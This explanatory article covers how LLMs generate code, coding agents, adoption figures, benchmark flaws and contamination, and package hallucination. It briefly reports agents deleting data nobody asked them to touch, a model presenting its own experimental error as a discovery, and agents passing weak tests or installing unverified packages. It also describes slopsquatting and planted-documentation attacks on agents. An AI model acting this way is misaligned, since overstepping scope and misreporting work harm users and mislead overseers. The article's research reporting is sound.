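# Large language models in software engineering: how they fail and why their behaviour is studied systematically

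## What do language models do in software and language work?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, including program code. It produces output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a bracket or a run of spaces. Programmers began using LLMs widely in 2021, at first to complete lines of code as they typed. By late 2026 they were also using them to repair bugs, write tests, review colleagues' changes and run commands on live systems. Outside programming, people use LLMs to sort, summarise and mark text. Most of these uses rely on the same general-purpose models, which generate code the same way they generate other text.

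### How a model produces code

Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. A forty-line function can take several hundred rounds.

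Temperature (T) controls how likely a model is to pick lower-scoring tokens. If the text so far is `for i in range(` and the only possible next tokens are `len`, `n` and `10`, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, `len` rises to about 87% and `10` falls below 2%. At T = 2, `len` falls to about 51% and `10` rises to about 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Developers often choose a low temperature when they want one dependable answer and a higher one when they want several different attempts to choose from.

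Sampling only moves forward, so once the model has produced a line that imports a particular library, everything after it tends to fit that line. Sampling also doesn't run the code or check whether a function exists. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text, adjusted by later training in which developers reward answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. Recent models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, which leaves room to correct mistakes, but the working is produced by the same sampling.

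The model's context is the text available to it at each round: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, any supplied files, and the output so far. The context has a maximum length. A company's private code was probably not in the training data, so the model can use it only if a person or a program adds the relevant files to the context. Much of the engineering in coding tools goes into choosing those files.

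### The tasks

Completion is the oldest use. A programmer types `def days_between(start, end):` and the editor suggests `return (end - start).days` in grey, which the programmer can accept with one keypress. Generation from a description starts from a request in ordinary prose, such as one for a script that renames every photograph in a folder by the date it was taken. Translation between programming languages starts from an existing program. A bank might want an old interest calculation moved from COBOL to Java, but COBOL does its sums in decimal while a careless Java version does them in binary fractions, so the totals no longer match to the penny.

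When a program misbehaves, the symptom can be far from the fault that needs repair. Google DeepMind (2025) gave an example from CodeMender, its agent for fixing security flaws. The crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, where the program had run past the end of a block of memory. The fault was in how the program kept track of nested elements while parsing an XML document, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

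Models also write test suites, which are sets of automated checks that run a program and compare what it does with what is expected. For `days_between`, a model might add a check that February 28 to March 1, 2024 is two days, since 2024 was a leap year. In code review, a model receives a proposed change and comments on it, for example by pointing out that a file stays open if the download fails halfway.

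Models also work with the prose that surrounds software. They summarise unfamiliar code for newcomers and write commit messages, the short notes that programmers store with each change ("Count purchases made on the last day of the month"). They revise requirements, the statements of what a program is supposed to do. Given "the page should load quickly", a model might object that nobody could test this and propose a limit of two seconds. In log analysis, a model may reduce ten thousand lines of a server's records to a single useful sentence, such as that the errors began a minute after the new version went live. Someone has to check a summary by reading it against the original, because it can't be tested by running it, as a function can.

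Language models also do similar tasks in general language processing. Classification assigns a label, as when a model marks a customer's message as a billing question or a fault report. Extraction pulls named items out of text, such as the parties, dates and sums in a contract. Summarisation shortens a document or a meeting. Grading is newer. One model receives a question, another model's answer and a marking guide, and returns a score. Developers use models for this because they want many thousands of answers marked, more than people can read. The model does all of these tasks by next-token prediction, and a classification is a very short continuation.

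### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers run it inside a scaffold, a program that supplies its tools, manages its context and calls it in a loop. Some papers call this a framework or a harness. The scaffold puts a description of each tool in the context. These tools might open a file, search the project or run a command. When the model writes a tool request in the agreed format, the scaffold carries it out, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a tool request, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. A coding agent is an LLM run in this way so that it can read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and the environment's responses during one task.

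In an invented example of the loop, a user of a bookkeeping program reports that the March total is too low because it leaves out everything bought on the 31st.

The agent searches the project for "monthly", opens the file it finds, and reaches a line that keeps only purchases earlier than `month_end`. To reproduce the fault, it writes a short script that records one purchase at 2 p.m. on March 31 and prints the March total. The scaffold runs the script and returns the output, which is zero. The agent changes `<` to `<=` and runs the script again, but the output is still zero because `month_end` stands for midnight at the *start* of March 31. With that result in its context, the model produces a second edit, which restores the `<` and moves the boundary to the start of April 1. The script then prints the correct total.

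The agent then turns its script into a permanent test and runs the whole test suite, in case the change has broken something elsewhere. Finally, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project, with a description for the developers who will review it.

The agent read the code, reproduced the fault, edited, tested and submitted a fix. A model answering in a single pass might well have stopped at the first edit, which looks plausible but does not fix the reported fault. The loop helped because the script reliably showed whether the fault remained, and the agent ran it again. The pull request description is also generated text, and whether it matches what the agent did is a separate question from whether the code works. Bug reports have also become a standard test for models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model is given a real open-source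 codebase and a real bug report and must produce a change that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from low single digits to near the ceiling in two years.

Real runs can be much longer. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) used Google's model to optimize a toolkit of about 205,000 lines that Google publishes for building agents. They wanted it to remove any noticeable delay the toolkit adds, without changing the public interface. The first attempt used a one-paragraph prompt and lasted about two hours. The agent spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited any of the toolkit's source. It found real slowdowns, but it also slightly altered a public data format and ran only 216 of the project's nearly 17,000 tests.

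For the second attempt, the engineers wrote the team's conventions into files that the agent could open, and switched on a mode that preserves the goal across compactions. When a trajectory outgrows the context, the scaffold compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary, and anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the model's context. During the 11-hour run, the agent took baseline measurements on four workloads, ran all 16,892 tests, and found a bug in its own work three minutes before it finished. Its pull request proposed six optimisations. Human reviewers accepted two, which cut the toolkit's preparation time in long sessions by about 40%. They rejected the other four, even though this was presumably one of the agent's better runs, since Google published the account to launch the model.

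### From suggestion to action

Coding tools went from autocomplete to that overnight run in about five years. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model with extra training on public code, and GitHub used it to build Copilot, which suggested completions inside the editor. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, programmers could ask for whole functions in conversation, though they still copied the code into their editor and ran it themselves. In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase "vibe coding" for describing what one wants and accepting the resulting code without much inspection. Two months later OpenAI released a coding agent, also named Codex.

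Better models account for much of this, but the programmer's role changed too. With autocomplete, a programmer could read each suggestion before it entered the file. An agent's command takes effect as soon as the scaffold runs it, and the user may see only the outcome. This is how some agents have deleted data that nobody had asked them to touch.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study for OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed usage records of the company's newer Codex. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Over the same half-year, the share of individual users who made at least one request for a job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That last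 figure is based on requests, whether or not Codex completed them.

### How much code models write

Google has reported the longest series of figures on how much of its new code AI generates. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% on April 22, 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers approve the code before it enters the codebase.

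People may still do a great deal of the work when models generate a high share of the code. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automatic. The 75% figure counts who produced the text of the code and does not include how much people steered and corrected the work.

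OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson bases the growth rate in the title on what the usage would cost outside customers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

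Industry-wide figures come mostly from surveys and are less reliable. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reported that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that 90% of developers use coding agents every week and that AI generates 47% of code. According to EconoTimes, the software company Sonar asked 1,149 professionals about 2025 and got an average of 42%, but this was the respondents' own estimate and included code that AI had "significantly assisted". Neither figure is comparable with Google's 75%, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. In a survey by Google Cloud (2025), 90% of respondents used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

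Work records are better evidence of these tools' effects than opinions are. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted coding assistants and agents at different times, the study could separate the tools' effect from the general trend. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With agents, the obstacle was review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, met the same obstacle when days of work with AI produced one enormous pull request that people then had to review and integrate.

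## What does a benchmark score show about a coding model?

Records of how a model performs at work take months to collect, so most of what outsiders know about a model in the first weeks after its release comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. A coding benchmark usually gives the model a task and runs the program it writes against held-out tests, which the model never sees. In most coding benchmarks, one failed test fails the whole task.

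A pass means that the program gave the expected result in the cases the test writers thought to include. For the `days_between` function, the tests might cover two dates a week apart, the same date twice, and the days immediately before and after a leap day. A function that returns 7, 0 and 2 passes, even if it crashes when one of the dates is missing, because no test covers that case.

### From passes to a score

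Because models sample their output at random, the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes its tests. To estimate it, they run a larger number of attempts, n, count how many pass, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of k attempts contains no success.

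Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. Seven of the ten fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The formula with combinations is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. A simpler method treats 30% as the model's true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, but its results are too low on average. The chance of at least one success climbs steeply as the success rate rises from zero and then flattens, so underestimating the rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The benchmark's overall score is the mean across its tasks.

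The choice of k depends on who will use the code. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can generate five versions and tell which one works, while pass@1 suits one who takes the first answer. Comparing the two figures also shows how much a model's results vary between attempts. If a model with a pass@1 of 0.30 solves the same 30% of tasks every time, its pass@5 is also 0.30. If it has a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@5 is about 0.83. Neither figure is the chance that all five attempts succeed, which matters more to anyone who needs consistent results.

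Small differences between models' scores often mean little because each score has a margin of error. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, that margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way.

### HumanEval, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021, together with the first Codex. It has 164 short Python problems, with about eight tests each. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the body. Codex passed 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt. By 2024 the leading models passed more than 90%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. HumanEval doesn't test work on larger programs, such as finding the right file or leaving other features intact, and it doesn't grade readability. Readability and correctness don't always change together. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested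 six older models and found that correctness dropped sharply on harder problems, while the gap in quality between the models' code and human code did not widen in the same way.

In SWE-bench, which a group based at Princeton released in 2023, a model must fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. One set of tests fails on the original project and should pass once the bug is fixed. A second set passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, to check that nothing else broke. The model solves a problem only if every test in both sets passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems. The best model solved about 2% of the original set in 2023, and the top score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026. Project maintainers reject some changes that pass the tests, so a score doesn't show how many of a model's fixes they would accept.

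Terminal-Bench, released in 2025 by researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute, tests agents that work by typing commands. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system that the agent can change freely) and a test script. The agent might have to compile an old program or fix a broken web server. When the agent stops, the script checks the state of the container, for instance by requesting a page from the server. The score doesn't reflect the steps the agent took or any damage to files that the script doesn't check.

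An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of office and freelance work and suspected that poorly suited scaffolds were lowering scores on two of them. On one of these two, the first models had an hour to finish projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average, and little of the relevant software was preinstalled.

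### Faulty tests

SWE-bench took its tests from the pull requests that fixed each bug. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and some reject any other fix. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one. It then worked with the benchmark's makers to publish the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The makers also moved the grading into containers, since some tests had failed only because of the computer they ran on.

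SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty problems. Its top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow rise. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

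In 49 of these tasks, the tests enforced details that the description never mentioned. The tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the problem but gave its function another name failed before any checks ran. In another 26, the tests covered extra features. The description of one task, for a mathematics library, reported one bug, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three, so models repaired the bug they were told about and failed the tests for the other two.

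The audit covered the hardest problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But 82 problems are 16% of 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score was already within three points of that.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups reviewed in parallel. Researchers working with coding agents judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unusable and withdrew its recommendation.

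Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, but the top score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In others, a model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or memorised it during training.

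Weak tests have long let incorrect programs pass. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval about eighty times as many tests, and pass rates fell because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Weak tests also make it easier for an agent to pass without doing the intended task.

### Answers in the training data

The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train models on public code. This can lead to what researchers call contamination, where a model has been trained on the bug, the discussion and the fix before it is tested.

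OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had identified as nearly impossible. One set of tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and placed it in roughly the right version of the web framework Django.

To see how far this went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, produced the exact correction to a rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

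That is good evidence that the models already contained the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers raised their scores. OpenAI found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, but it gave no corrected score. OpenAI is also one of the companies the benchmark ranks, though it published the transcripts, so others can try the same questions. The same method revealed fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model recited a complete fix.

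The obvious remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private, and OpenAI has called for more of this. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a benchmark. They could find the faults in SWE-bench only because its problems, tests and reference fixes were public. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026. It passed one, graded three as flawed, and could not judge four more because too little about them had been published.

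### Tasks unlike real work

A benchmark can have sound tests and fresh problems and still leave out most of a programmer's job. SWE-bench starts from a written report of a bug that somebody has already decided to fix. At work, a programmer may have to find out what the customer wants, ask a colleague why the old code was written that way, and revise the work after feedback. Brand and Burnham found the same limits in the three benchmarks they reviewed, where a model receives one fixed prompt and returns one set of results. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained muted, as Epoch AI observed.

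More realistic tasks are harder to grade automatically. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to write 38 real applications from scratch, given a short description of each. No model passed more than 45% of the functional tests. The models had to write each application in a single pass without running any code, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would perform. In a side experiment on one application, which hides messages inside images, GPT-5.2 scored 0.17 from the description alone and 0.67 when it also received the module layout that the tests expected. Most of the difference came from names and file locations that didn't match that layout. Pan and colleagues then supplied the layout for every task, which made the grading fairer but the tasks less realistic, because programmers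 have to choose the layout in real work.

### Grading by hand

People can grade open-ended work that tests can't. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong 2026). No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

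Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explained the scoring behind these percentages in an earlier round, in October. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share of them that the model's work meets. Epoch could hand a task over to a model that scored 100%, but at 65% it would reject the work or send it back, and someone would first have to find the mistakes. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a discovery about those models' abilities. Automatic tests could easily miss this error, because the experiment ran and produced a finding.

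The gap between the two leading models in November is odd, because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. This may be partly because a single number hides different strengths. Lee compared the models' predecessors in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to follow the same pattern. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering.

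This can't be the whole explanation, because the predecessors had the same difference in profile and still tied at 65% in Epoch's October round. A likelier reason is that the index is built from tasks with clear answers, while Epoch's tasks also call for judgement. Hong and colleagues found that models did worst where they had to exercise judgement or infer a style from examples. Two models could be equally good at everything the index measures and still differ in judgement. Chance may also have played a part. The October round had only eleven tasks, so a model that went from zero to full marks on two of them would gain 18 points.

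Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic charting task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Scores in this project will therefore tend to understate progress from one round to the next.

### What benchmarks are good for

Hand grading takes hours of skilled work for each model. Once someone has written a test suite, grading another thousand attempts takes only computer time, so a developer can compare dozens of versions of a model during training. The grading is also repeatable: two laboratories that run the same tests on the same program should get the same verdict, while two human reviewers may disagree. Nogueira and colleagues count repeatability among the basic requirements of a benchmark, along with portability between computers and tasks that represent real use.

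Benchmark gains were also real, even where the scores were inflated. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients once paid for, mostly design and multimedia work with some web applications and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release and on 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Better scaffolds account for some of that increase. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

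METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. They were randomly assigned help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had scored 15.8% and Opus 4.6 had scored 4%, although Opus 4.6 used an older scaffold. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, but nobody could have predicted from the fourfold difference in scores that people would finish this job 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5.

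## Why do models name software packages that do not exist?

HumanEval's short problems need only standard Python, but most real programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers have published. Programmers download packages from public online collections called registries. Python's main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which listed about 857,000 names in July 2026. JavaScript's is npm, which listed about 4.2 million. Running `pip install` or `npm install` with a name downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

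A package hallucination occurs when a model names a nonexistent package as if a programmer could install it. The name may appear in an install command, code that loads the package, or ordinary advice.

### How a false name arises

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked for JavaScript code to set up a toolkit that records what a running program does. The model's code loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line loaded a real package, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

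After a model produces `@opentelemetry/`, `auto` is a likely continuation because a real package name begins that way. The model may then close the quotation mark, which makes `@opentelemetry/auto` the full name, and sampling does not include a check of that name against the registry.

Package names are prone to this error because they follow conventions. Many Python names join `py` to a subject, and many npm names join a product to a function. A model trained on thousands of these names can generate new ones that fit the pattern, but its training text contains no list of unpublished combinations.

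Another source of confusion is that the name that loads a Python package often differs from the name that installs it. A program loads the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the install command is `pip install opencv-python`. Import lines appear in almost every Python file and install commands in far fewer, so a model may well put the import name after `pip install`. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) point out in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that people make the same mistake, with a placeholder package named `sklearn` getting more than 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who mean `scikit-learn`.

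### Invented functions and misused functions

A model can also make mistakes when using a package that exists. A package's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers to other programs. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, define API hallucination as calling an invented function or attribute of a real, correctly imported package. In API misuse, the function is real but the model calls it incorrectly. Their example is a call to `pandas.merge`, which combines two tables, that passes the tables in the wrong order. A call meant to keep every row of one table would then keep every row of the other, without reporting an error.

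Security researchers have paid a lot of attention to invented package names, a seemingly minor mistake, because anyone can register them. An invented function, by contrast, usually causes an error when the program reaches it, and a stranger can't make it work because only the package's maintainers can add functions.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of the problem in *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 that anyone could download. Half the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of widely used packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

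Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task needed. They compared the answers with lists of every name on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

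Most of these names came from direct questions about packages, so the rates apply better to users who ask a model what to install than to users who just run its code. The rates may also be slightly low, because a made-up name that somebody had already registered would have counted as real.

Further tests on four of the models, in Python, showed that many false names recur when a prompt is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced a false name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Excluding unlikely tokens from sampling didn't lower the rate of false names. For many prompts, the false name is probably the model's most likely output, so a low temperature won't remove it. A high temperature does add errors, and GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% at the maximum setting of 2.

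Misspelling explains only some of the names. About 13% of the distinct false Python names were within two characters of a real one, while nearly half differed by six or more. Packages that PyPI had since removed made up 0.17%, and real JavaScript packages that the models had offered for Python made up another 8.7%. Models gave false names more often for recent topics, which fits the idea that they fall back on naming patterns where they have seen few examples. Spracklen and colleagues left the underlying cause open.

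### The 2026 replication

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected one response per prompt, or 199,840 in all. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist.

| Model | False share of package mentions | Responses with a false name | Refusals | Responses with a false name, leaving out refusals |
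|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of nonexistent packages per mention but the lowest per response, partly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The last column, calculated from the two before it, corrects for this and puts the model third, though it may still understate the rate if the prompts GPT-5.4-mini refused were harder. The number of packages per response also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named about 50% more packages per answered prompt than GPT-5.4-mini, which gave it more chances to name a false one.

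The gap between open and commercial models has closed for at least one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which names nonexistent packages about as often as Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate has hardly changed since GPT-4 Turbo. But the comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines and did not ask the models Spracklen's follow-up questions. That difference might help explain why every model now gives more false names for Python than for JavaScript, when the 2024 study found the opposite. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which could make the 2026 rates too low.

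Counting rules greatly affect the results. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper checked names against package lists from 2025. For the fourth version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate on the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as false only if the package did not exist when the model produced it.

With these checks and some stricter rules, the rates fell by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's false mentions dropped from 1,394 to 1,098. Most of the 296 that Churilov removed (189) were correct import names for real packages, which the earlier versions had mistaken for package names. Another 51, found by the live lookups, named packages that already existed.

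A similar mistake inflated the results in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Eight models, some of them very small, averaged 24.7% false package names in Python. The figure rose to 32.3% when the count wrongly included modules that come with Python.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names in the study but about 42% of all false mentions. Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. The models probably trained on many of the same tutorials and forum posts, where people refer to packages by informal names. They may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, code for the web framework Ember imports `@ember/service`, but that module is part of Ember's main package and not a separate one. If these explanations are right, a fix by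 one AI company would not remove the names from its competitors' models.

### Slopsquatting

In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes harmful code under a package name that models tend to invent, and waits for somebody to install it. The attack works even if the code the model wrote has no security flaw. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word in April 2025. It combines "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names. Names that a model invents repeatedly are the most useful to an attacker because they are predictable.

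People do install packages with these invented names. The security researcher Bar Lanyado found that models recommended a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`, and uploaded an empty one under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, although download counts include automated copying. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a more recent demonstration against popular AI assistants.

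There is much less evidence of real attacks. Some of the best comes from the list of shared names, which Churilov published by mistake on April 30, 2026, and which stayed public until November 7. If attackers were looking for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than the others. Over about six months, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

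The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Churilov calculated that it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, and people had downloaded the archived list just 20 times. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so not every registration is an attack. Of the 25 new packages, one carried malware, one was empty and one was a placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

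Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed by the time of the study. Nobody has shown that attackers chose these names because models produce them. Attackers were already registering names that people were likely to type by mistake before programmers used language models, and models make many of the same mistakes.

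Reports of slopsquatting need the same caution. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a campaign from August 2026, but its researchers thought the names could also have been randomly generated, and they gave no example of a model suggesting one. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) found that many of the names combined terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words, which a simple script could do without a language model.

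### Do agents notice the error?

A coding agent can often correct a false name by itself. If it tries to install a package that nobody has registered, the installer returns an error, and the agent can look for the right name. This probably corrects most false names, since about 99% of those that Churilov tracked were still unregistered after six months. Such corrections may also help explain why Al Hasan and Biswas found only one package hallucination among 547 reported incidents.

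But once somebody has registered the name, the installer gives no such error. It downloads the package normally, and the package may run its own code during installation, before anyone has read it.

Agents do install unfamiliar packages without checking them. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered an unclaimed package name mentioned in a company's documentation, and in less than an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted their server. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 web domains had unclaimed references of this kind. The wrong names in these cases came from documentation, but the installer would also give no warning if an agent used a wrong name from its own model.

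Bagmar and Saraf tested this more systematically by placing wrong package names in the setup instructions of sample projects and trying nine combinations of scaffold and model. The agents caught almost all the obvious misspellings, but some installed plausible variants, such as a real name without its hyphen. The agents pointed out the problem after 68 of the 91 wrong installations, which is too late if the package runs code as it installs. None of the four scaffolds automatically checked packages before installation.

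A package name can exist but belong to the wrong package, so checking only that it exists is not enough. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `pip install tabula` to someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`, whereas `tabula` formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

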